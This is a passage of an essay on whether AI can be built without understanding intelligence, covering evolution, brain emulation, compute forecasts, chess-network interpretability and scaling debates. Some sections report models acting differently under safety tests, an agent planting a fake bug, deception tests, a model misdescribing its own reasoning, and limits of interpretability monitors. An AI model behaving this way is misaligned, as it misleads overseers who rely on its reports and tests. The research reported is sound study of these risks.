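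So the first aircraft needed good measurements, a formula that fitted them and one idea from birds. It didn't need a full theory, but trial and error wasn't enough either, since trial and error with bad figures had produced the 1901 glider. AI developers do something similar when they train small networks and extrapolate to larger ones. But the Wrights could measure the lift on a model wing, and everyone agreed on what it meant to fly, whereas nobody has an equally simple measure of intelligence.

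### What evolution shows

Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so understanding is not strictly necessary. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both went further, inferring that human engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to build human-level intelligence before long.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in the argument. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere, because whoever asks the question is bound to have intelligent ancestors. The chance of the observation is 100% on both hypotheses, so under the odds rule for milestones it leaves the odds unchanged.

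There are two ways to rescue the argument. Some philosophers hold that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. There would be far more such observers if intelligence were easy to evolve, so this rule favours that hypothesis, though Shulman and Bostrom note that it does so almost regardless of the evidence, which some find objectionable. The other way is to look for facts that people need not have observed. Octopuses and crows solve problems cleverly, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of these lineages had large brains. People would still exist if octopuses were stupid, so octopus intelligence is evidence that some steps towards intelligence are not extraordinarily hard. It is not evidence of how hard the earlier, shared steps were, or the last step to human intelligence, which happened only once. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that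 intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many specific reasons why it might be, and so should raise confidence in human-level AI somewhat.

They also estimated what it would cost to rerun evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at 10^24, a deliberately high figure, and raised the total to 10^25 to allow for all other animals. A very simple simulation needs about 1,000 calculations a second for each neuron, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running a billion times faster:

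10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 calculations a second

Their estimates ranged from 10^31 with simpler neurons to 10^44 with more detailed ones. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. They estimated that computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so closing the gap of 10^21 would take about 140 years.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for resisting parasites. Shulman and Bostrom said this might cut the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. A cut of 5 would shorten the wait to about 107 years and a cut of 10 to about 74, while with a cut of 25, the computers of 2012 were already fast enough. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how cleverly engineers search. Evolution proves that blind search can work, but a builder who wants results within a lifetime will need some understanding to guide the search.

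### What a circuit does and how it does it

Byrnes thinks neuroscientists and AI researchers often mean different things by "understanding the brain". Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about 30 neurons that produces a rhythm for the stomach. Neuroscientists have had its wiring diagram for decades and still cannot fully explain how it works, because the cells change over time and differ from one animal to the next. But a programmer can produce the useful result, a steady rhythm, with a single line of code.

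He argues that this holds widely. If a circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, then write a program that does the same. He is most confident about the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict and act. He is less confident about the older parts that control instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, and then it would have no tidy explanation.

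In a later series on brain-like AI, Byrnes applied the same thinking to learning. He argued that most of the human brain starts with little useful content and learns the rest during life. If so, engineers would have to discover how the brain learns, but not the trillions of connections that learning produces. People already work this way when they train a network to read digits. The size of the genome fits his view, since 50 million bytes could describe a method of learning but not an adult's knowledge.

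The argument is weakest when it moves from a crab's stomach rhythm to thought. Neuroscientists knew what the crab circuit was for before they studied how it worked, but nobody can yet describe the neocortex's computation precisely enough to program it. Byrnes calls his confidence a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists who know more than he does expect the work to take centuries. But they may mean a complete account of every cell, which an engineer would not need.

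### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would not require understanding even the learning rules. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them. Software would trace each cell and its connections through the images, and a computer would simulate the result. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

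Allen and Greaves had anticipated this in a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* picked up. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, they wrote, is not enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together. The roundworm *C. elegans* supports their point. Biologists published a map of its 302 neurons in 1986, but nearly four decades later nobody had turned it into a simulation that behaves like the worm in every respect. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or how chemicals in the worm's body change the neurons' behaviour.

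Larger maps, called connectomes, have appeared quickly in recent years. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A year later, another team released a map of the complete central nervous system of a male, with about 167,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project described a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Its researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, which provides some of the information that a map alone leaves out.

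The fly map has proved more useful than Allen and Greaves might have expected. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the fly's brain using the same crude model for every neuron, and set the strength of each link between neurons mainly by counting the connections between them. When they activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the simulation correctly identified neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The simulation required some theory of how neurons fire but no theory of fly intelligence. It was still far from a simulated fly that learns and moves around as a real one does.

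A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly's nervous system. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes). At the same resolution, images of a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up about 1.7 × 10^21 bytes.

Forecasters date brain emulation by estimating when scanning, storage and computing will all be good enough. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom expected sufficiently fast supercomputers by 2019 if simple firing neurons were enough, by 2033 if the simulation had to include the neurons' electrical behaviour in detail, and by 2044 if it had to include their chemistry. Supercomputers reached the first level in 2022, three years later than forecast, but no human emulation followed because nobody has the scan. The dates span 25 years because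 researchers don't know which details matter, so emulation needs at least enough theory to settle that.

People could also copy a brain without learning how to improve it. Kevin Korb, a computer scientist at Monash University, told Kruel that if machines reached human level by mimicking recordings of a brain, he saw almost no chance that they would quickly become vastly superhuman. He expected rapid progress to follow if people instead reached human level by working out how intelligence should be designed.

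### From biology to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. By this she meant AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is a different threshold from human-level machine intelligence. She called her biological comparisons anchors. The three most relevant here are:

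| Anchor | What it compares training with | Calculations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | A brain's activity from birth to age 30 | 10^24, then multiplied by about 1,000 because machines may be less efficient | 5% |
| Neural network | Training a network roughly as powerful as a brain with current methods | Depends on how long each training task takes | 65% |
| Evolution | The activity of all our ancestors' nervous systems | About 10^41 | 10% |

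She gave another 10% to an anchor based on the size of the genome and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all these figures were too low.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, explains that Cotra got the lifetime figure of about 10^24 calculations by multiplying the brain's estimated 10^15 calculations a second by 30 years, rounded to 10^9 seconds. For the neural network anchor, suppose a machine needs 10^16 calculations a second and 10^14 training examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^30 calculations. If the machine has to act for 12 days (about a million seconds) before anyone can tell how well it did, training takes 10^36.

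Cotra then estimated when someone would be able to afford each amount of computation, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and better training methods. If these together quadrupled effective computation every year, a millionfold difference in the requirement would delay the date by only ten years, so a wide range of requirements can still give a usable forecast. Her median forecast was about 2050.

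Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that a brain and a machine may use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will use 20 watts. Moravec had used a similar method in 1988, estimating the brain's computing power and expecting supercomputers to match people by 2010. Yudkowsky thought that the computation required depends on what researchers know, and that a new idea could cut it by an enormous, unpredictable factor.

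Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered that the report was more useful for setting limits than for picking a year. If even the evolution figure might become affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI will take longer. Yudkowsky's criticism does not undermine this reply, because new ideas would only bring the date forward. However, being able to afford that much computation does not guarantee that anyone will know how to use it.

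Byrnes made the opposite objection. Cotra gave lifetime learning little weight partly because companies could already have afforded such a training run and had not produced transformative AI. But Byrnes pointed out that if the brain learns by a method nobody has discovered, no company could have used it. Modern neural networks took about seven years to get from their first big success, in 2012, to GPT-2. He guessed that three to six years might be enough for a newly discovered method that could reuse existing chips and expertise. Training might add less than five years. On his assumptions, which he did not fully believe, transformative AI could plausibly arrive less than ten years after the discovery and cost under $10 million to train. Eray Özkural, a computer scientist, had given Kruel similar figures, $10 million and ten years, for training a machine in basic science.

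This gives an interval but no calendar date, because the date of the discovery is unknown. It would also give the clearest warning, since the interval would begin when a learning method that matched the brain's was published. Training runs have meanwhile passed the unadjusted lifetime figure. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, 20 times that figure. This would be expected if today's methods learn much less efficiently than brains do.

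In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forward to about 2040, partly because she now thought that automating AI research might be enough. In a discussion published in November 2023, she gave a median of about 13 years, or roughly 2036, for machines able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Training methods have also improved faster than she originally assumed. She had expected them to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models the halving took about eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. Yudkowsky was right that ideas could matter that much, although much of this progress came from steadily accumulating improvements rather than a single discovery.

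### A child's words and a machine's

Language models offer the most direct test of whether engineers must understand human learning. Children hear roughly two to seven million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which these models divide text. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, at least 270,000 times as many as the child has heard.

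A child also sees, touches and acts. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, close to the amount of text in Qwen3's training data. But vision cannot be the main reason children learn language so quickly, because children born blind also learn to speak well.

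Inherited knowledge cannot replace all that reading either. Kurzweil estimates that the human genome compresses to 50 million bytes. Even if all of them stored facts about the world, they would equal only about one two-millionth of Qwen3's training text. Genes could still supply a better way of learning, which takes far less space than facts.

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, some of it speech addressed to children. One of the best entries in 2024, GPT-BERT, picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair about 86% of the time. It scored just under 60% on a test of basic knowledge about objects, places and people, where guessing would score 50%. A model trained on a child-sized amount of text therefore learns a good deal of grammar but remains far behind a 13-year-old in knowledge of the world.

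Imitating how children learn has helped surprisingly little. In the first round, many teams ordered the training text from simple to difficult, as a child might meet it, but most gained nothing. Changes to the network's design and training objective worked better. Entries that used more computation, often by going over the same text many times, also tended to score higher, so the organisers allowed at most ten passes for 2025.

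Other researchers have kept the data small and used more computation. Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) that they could match a standard training method with about a fifth of the data. They started from 200 million tokens, trained larger networks with stronger safeguards against memorising, and combined the predictions of several. In early 2026 the start-up Q Labs reported a tenfold reduction in data at 100 million tokens, also by combining large networks. Neither group relied on a theory of how children learn. But even if a tenfold reduction carried over to the largest models, Qwen3 would still need 27,000 times as much data as the child.

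Once trained, a model can sometimes learn from as little material as a person. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it did worse translating Kalamang into English. It had needed training on a vast amount of text before it could learn this quickly, and it retained the new language only while the material remained in its input.

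Language models make it hard to argue that engineers must copy human learning before they can build a broadly capable machine. The models still need more data than people do to learn the same thing, but whether that matters depends on the work. A model can learn to write or program from trillions of words of existing text, but there is no comparable record of how a particular factory or family works. A machine that had to learn such things on the spot would have to do so from about as much experience as a new employee gets.

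## Do the makers of today's systems understand how they work?

The developers of a large language model know its entire architecture because they wrote it, including how many layers it has, what arithmetic each layer does and how the results pass from one layer to the next. They also know the training rule that adjusts the connection strengths, or weights. Anyone with a copy of the finished model can print every weight and record every multiplication behind an answer.

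Such a record falls short of mechanistic understanding because it can run to hundreds of billions of multiplications for a single word and doesn't let anyone predict what the model will do with a different question. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, look for parts with a recognisable function and for steps that people can follow and test. Chess networks suit this work because players already have names for what matters in a position, and a strong program can check which move is right.

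### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely through self-play, so any human ideas about the game in its network did not come from human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such ideas with a tool called a linear probe.

The network they studied has 20 layers, each of which turns a position into 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight of its own and adds up the results:

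estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄a₁₆₃₈₄ + b

To look for king safety, for example, the researchers took 100,000 positions from human games and the king safety score that an older version of Stockfish gave each one. They then fitted the probe's weights to bring its estimates close to those scores, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero, and tested it on 30,000 new positions. They deliberately kept the probe simple because a more powerful program might work out king safety for itself from where the pieces stand. A weighted sum can hardly do that, so if it succeeds, the network must already have computed most of what is needed to judge king safety.

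The probes found many human concepts. After 64,000 training steps, a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, so the network had computed something about the opponent's options before any search began. Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000 of a million, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never became readable.

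A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept. The activations might track something else that tends to occur with king safety, or the network might compute king safety without using it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that their method measures only correlation. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its moves change.

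### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, made such changes in Leela Chess Zero. They switched off its search and studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. In one position, White wins by putting a knight on g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then giving checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the mate that follows, information about h4 should affect the choice.

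The researchers ran the network on the real position and then on an altered one, with a small change that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected a weaker version's. They copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the real one, let the network finish, and measured how far its confidence in the right move had fallen.

They did this for about 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, copying the square where the player's second move would land cut the odds of the right first move by enough, on average, to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Copying the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would have lowered it only to about 37%. A probe also identified the player's second move from the activations 92% of the time.

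So the network looks ahead on at least some hard puzzles, although nobody programmed it to. A chess network that plays "without search" may still consider future moves internally. But Jenner's team does not know the exact algorithm, and studied only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker version did not.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues tried to cover a whole Leela network by approximating every layer with a large set of simpler parts called features, only a few of which are active at once. In one position, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced this to features that put too much weight on a pawn's defensive role.

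That explains a mistake, and the team could test parts of the explanation by suppressing features. But the labels are incomplete. For example, one feature seems to detect that the opponent's queen is threatening mate. When the feature was active, there was such a threat 67% of the time, but it was active in only 10% of the cases where there was one. The team thinks this is because the network splits such tasks among several features.

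### Ideas that people do not already have

McGrath's probes could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones by searching AlphaZero's activations for patterns that distinguished its preferred line of play from weaker ones. They kept the patterns that carried information missing from human games and that helped another network that lacked the concept. In one resulting position, most players would continue their attack with a rook capture, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board.

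Four leading grandmasters chose moves in positions like this one, studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations, and then tried new positions, where they agreed with AlphaZero more often than before. The sample was small, and because the study compared the players with their own earlier results, practice may explain part of the gain. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than from a stated principle, so they may have acquired the skill without anyone being able to explain how the network produces it.

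Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They probed the transformer that Ruoss's team had trained on Stockfish's scores, looking for six concepts such as knight outposts and control of the centre. Probes detected concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically with only 50% to 65% accuracy by layer 15 of 18. They describe these deeper layers as increasingly alien.

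McGrath's team had seen a similar fall in AlphaZero for threats and material, and offered a more ordinary explanation. Later layers may use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum.

Lomasov's team also tested the network on Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Probes trained on ordinary positions detected knight outposts 84% of the time in ordinary chess, but only 72% of the time in Chess960. The team concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns. Its much weaker play at Chess960 supports that conclusion, but some of the drop in detection may come from the probes, since they too were trained on ordinary positions.

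### Inside language models

Adam Karvonen trained a small network like a language model, but only on lists of chess moves. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the network represents the board internally and uses that representation. General-purpose language models are harder to study because nobody has a list of the concepts they might contain.

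In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied a method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute network to imitate the model using features that people can usually label. For a given question, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and drew the main contributions as a diagram. They tested such diagrams by suppressing features in the original model.

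One diagram shows how the model adds 36 and 59. Some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers and produce a total of about 92. Others respond only to the last digits, and for a 6 and a 9 they produce a total that ends in 5. Later features combine the two results to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Nobody had programmed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do, which was not the method it had used.

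Lindsey's team reported that tracing gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only part of the computation.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach. They measured how a small change in a model's activations at each layer would alter the chance of each word appearing then or later, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. These averages, which they call the Jacobian lens, let them turn the activations at any moment into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce.

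For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of the activations that stands for "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, and the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

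These figures come from questions that the researchers chose because they had a known middle step, so they don't show that the lens explains 70% of what the models do. The activity the lens can read never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a model's activations, and much of the rest matters. For example, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens also names only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its word lists make no sense even to the people who built it.

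### Do these models count as understood?

People designed every operation in a language model, and the training rule is public, so the architecture and training are understood. Some engineers conclude that nothing about these models is mysterious. By that standard, AlphaZero would also have counted as fully understood in 2017, before anyone knew whether its network contained any human concepts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that when a model summarises a document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another, and he hoped that by 2027 researchers would be able to detect most problems in a model by examining its internals. Within weeks, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that this goal may be unattainable. They argued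 that a network's behaviour may come from so many small contributions that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could be accurate. They recommended studying models at a higher level, much as meteorologists study storms without tracking each molecule. Later that year Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said he no longer saw a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what models are thinking, though he still found partial methods useful.

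These people disagree less about the facts than about what an explanation should let people predict. Developers can already predict some averages. OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by extrapolating from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. That forecast doesn't show how the model will answer a particular question. In the spider experiment, the researchers made a narrower but more demanding kind of prediction. They said in advance what a change inside the model would do and were right more often than not. By that standard, the makers understand parts of some behaviours, but nobody has shown that they understand a whole model.

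### Before, after or along the way

Understanding has usually come after the capability. DeepMind announced AlphaZero's chess results in 2017, while McGrath's study appeared in 2021 and Schut's in 2023. Gurnee's team worked mostly on models from late 2025, and Anthropic had released newer ones by the time the study came out.

In a few small cases, understanding came before building. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which converts a short human-written program directly into the weights of a transformer. Every part of such a network has a known function before the network runs, but the programs only do things like sorting a list or counting symbols. Deep Blue is a more impressive case, since its team wrote the evaluation rules themselves, but it had no trained network to explain.

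Understanding has also helped engineers build better networks. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues then used small tasks based on this ability to learn why a rival type of network was worse than transformers at language. They redesigned the rival to do those tasks, and it came close to matching transformers. A partial account of one mechanism was enough to guide this design, though transformers had already been working for five years.

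In a more recent example, results from Gurnee's team suggested that a model reasons silently with the same representations it would use to speak. If so, training it to talk about honesty when someone interrupts a task should affect what it does when nobody interrupts. The team trained Haiku 4.5 this way, then tested it without asking it to talk about honesty. In one test, the model had to report on a search for software bugs in which an agent had found none and planted a fake one. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

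When the researchers removed the representations of ethical words that had become more active, the score rose again to 0.22, so the improvement depended almost entirely on those representations. In a second test, which gave the model hidden instructions to deceive a user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 and rose to 0.23 after the removal. But the same kind of removal also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48, so part of the trained model's rise may have been unrelated to the training.

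### Understanding in order to trust

Developers built capable language models without any of these findings. Trusting a model does not always require mechanistic understanding either. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, but scientists still disagree about exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Doctors trust these drugs because they have tested them on a great many patients and monitor each patient closely.

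Unlike an anaesthetic, a language model may work differently when it is being tested. Gurnee's team found that during some safety tests, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways that had not appeared in the ordinary test, so developers who relied only on its outward behaviour would have trusted it too much.

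Finding a sound mechanism inside a model is not enough to predict its behaviour either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer would have chosen in the Leela network Jenner's team had studied. In 8,648 hard puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the network's final choice was wrong. The look-ahead was working much as Jenner's team had described, but later layers overrode it in favour of safer-looking moves. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. Steering the network away from this preference for safety recovered 71.7% of them. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have expected the network to solve these puzzles.

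Gurnee and colleagues' lens needs little enough computation to check large numbers of transcripts and flag suspicious ones, but they do not think it is sufficient for monitoring a model. It might miss a plan that depends on a concept with no single-token name. It might also miss a harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough, because well-practised tasks such as continuing a Spanish passage bypass the representations the lens reads.

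## Are new breakthroughs still needed?

One of the researchers who replied anonymously to Kruel in 2011 thought AI had reached an impasse and would need "a conceptual breakthrough from someone comparable to Newton or Einstein" to get past it. Until then, the researcher expected plenty of useful technology, such as programs good at guessing which films people want to watch, but nothing intelligent in the way people are.

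Korea JoongAng Daily's *Scientists weigh what AI really knows at Daesung science forum* reports a talk in which Kim Jae-kyoung, a mathematician at the South Korean university KAIST, compared today's AI to Kepler rather than Newton. Kepler worked out from years of observations that planets move in ellipses, but he could not say why. Newton explained the ellipses, along with falling apples and the tides. Kim gave an example from biology, where data are scarce. Adding up the known effects of two separate gene changes predicted their combined effect better than five well-known AI models did.

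Kim was talking about AI systems, but the comparison also fits the people who build them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the computation grow. Engineers have relied on that curve since, without an agreed explanation of its shape. So no Newton has appeared, yet machines now do far more than recommend films. The field did not stay stuck, although the anonymous researcher could reply that these machines are not intelligent the way people are.

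### What kind of progress it has been

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. It got about 15% wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. The basic type of network and its training rule both dated from the 1980s, but the team had more labelled photographs (1.2 million), faster graphics cards made for video games, and several new tricks that improved training.

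The transformer, introduced in 2017, was more of a new idea. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time and carried a summary forward. In a transformer, a word can draw directly on any earlier word, and chips can process a whole passage at once during training. In 2024, OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason by having it attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeeded. Learning from rewards was decades old, but nobody had made it work this well on a language model.

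In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much such ideas had contributed. An earlier estimate held that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small networks, these could account for a factor of less than 10. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older networks grows with the amount of computation. The transformer therefore produced much of the gain, but only because companies were spending far more on computation, so it makes little sense to credit either one alone.

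*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that whether scaling will suffice is arguably the central disagreement in forecasting artificial general intelligence, now the usual name for roughly what Kruel asked about. Some of the disagreement is about how big an advance must be to count as a breakthrough. Two people could expect the same future but disagree about whether AI needs a breakthrough, because one means an advance as big as Newton's and the other means something like the transformer.

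### What the doubters think is missing

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in a talk that April, LeCun called it "complete BS" that language models would reach human-level intelligence. He argues that a system should not act unless it can predict what its action will do. For that it needs a world model, a program that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. A planner can then try out actions in the model before choosing one. LeCun thinks such models have to learn from video, sound and other sensory data.

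LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is working on a design that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. A system that had to predict every pixel in a video of a tree would waste computation on the movement of individual leaves, when planning only requires knowing that the tree will still be there. Meta built an early version, V-JEPA 2, while LeCun was still at the company. It was trained on more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings, and Meta reported in 2025 that robot arms using it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. That is a good result from so little robot data, though picking up and placing objects is a small part of what LeCun wants machines to do.

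LeCun accepts that language models are useful. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he grants that they are becoming very good at writing code, but also faults them for lacking lasting memory. His claim that they cannot foresee consequences is too broad if it covers all neural networks trained to predict. Leela's chess network, for example, learned to look ahead. But the consequences of a chess move are exact, unlike those of dropping a plate, so LeCun may still be right about the physical world. At the Brown lecture he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

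Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, sees a longer list of smaller problems. Fortune (2025) reported his view that artificial general intelligence is at least a decade away and that companies exaggerate what their agents can do. Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that by "agent" Karpathy means something closer to an employee or intern. That is a much harder standard to meet than the usual meaning, a model that takes actions on a computer.

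Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that models cannot remember what someone taught them last week, are clumsy with computers and learn inefficiently from rewards. A model may try a mathematics problem hundreds of times. Training then strengthens every step of the attempts that ended in the right answer, including any wrong turns, because the only feedback is the final result. A person would review the attempt and work out which parts had helped. Karpathy called such problems tractable but difficult, so he does not seem to think a fundamental breakthrough is needed. Some of these problems have already eased. In January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80% of it to agents.

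Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet, was chief scientist at OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, criticises how today's models learn. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divides the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, with a second age of research to follow. He asked his interviewer, Patel, to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He compared today's models to an extreme version of the first student, because their makers train them on every contest problem they can find. The models do brilliantly on tests, but when asked to fix a bug, they put back the one they removed a minute earlier.

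Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He has ideas about what that is but will not discuss them publicly. This is understandable because he runs a company, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the missing thing is close.

### The case for carrying on

At an Axios event in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, guessed that AI needed one or two more big breakthroughs. He also wanted companies to push scaling as far as possible, because he thought it would be at least a key part of the final system and might be all of it.

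Dario Amodei went further when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He put the chance of having machines that could do the work of "a country of geniuses" within ten years at about 90%. He said that training with rewards now shows the same steady gains from extra computation that text prediction did. He also expected the skills learned this way to transfer more widely as companies added more kinds of task, as had happened with text prediction. The first GPT model learned from a narrow set of texts and did not transfer well to other material, but GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web, did much better.

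He doubted that learning on the job was a separate obstacle. A model can take in a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 words, which a person would need about 50 hours to read. The model does not retain the text after the conversation ends, just as Gemini did not retain Kalamang, but for many jobs a week's reading may be enough background.

All these people have money or reputation at stake. LeCun raised over $1 billion for an alternative to language models, Sutskever raised $3 billion for research he considers neglected, and Amodei sells language models. Amodei and Sutskever disagree about whether skill on training tasks carries over to tasks nobody trained for, which people can test.

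### What the AAAI survey asked

Sceptics most often quote a survey finding from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. In AAAI (2025), published that March, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence.

The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Companies build the largest models, so the sample underrepresents people who work on them, but it also underrepresents people with a financial stake in the outcome. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with bodies, so the 76% may not be 76% of all 475 respondents.

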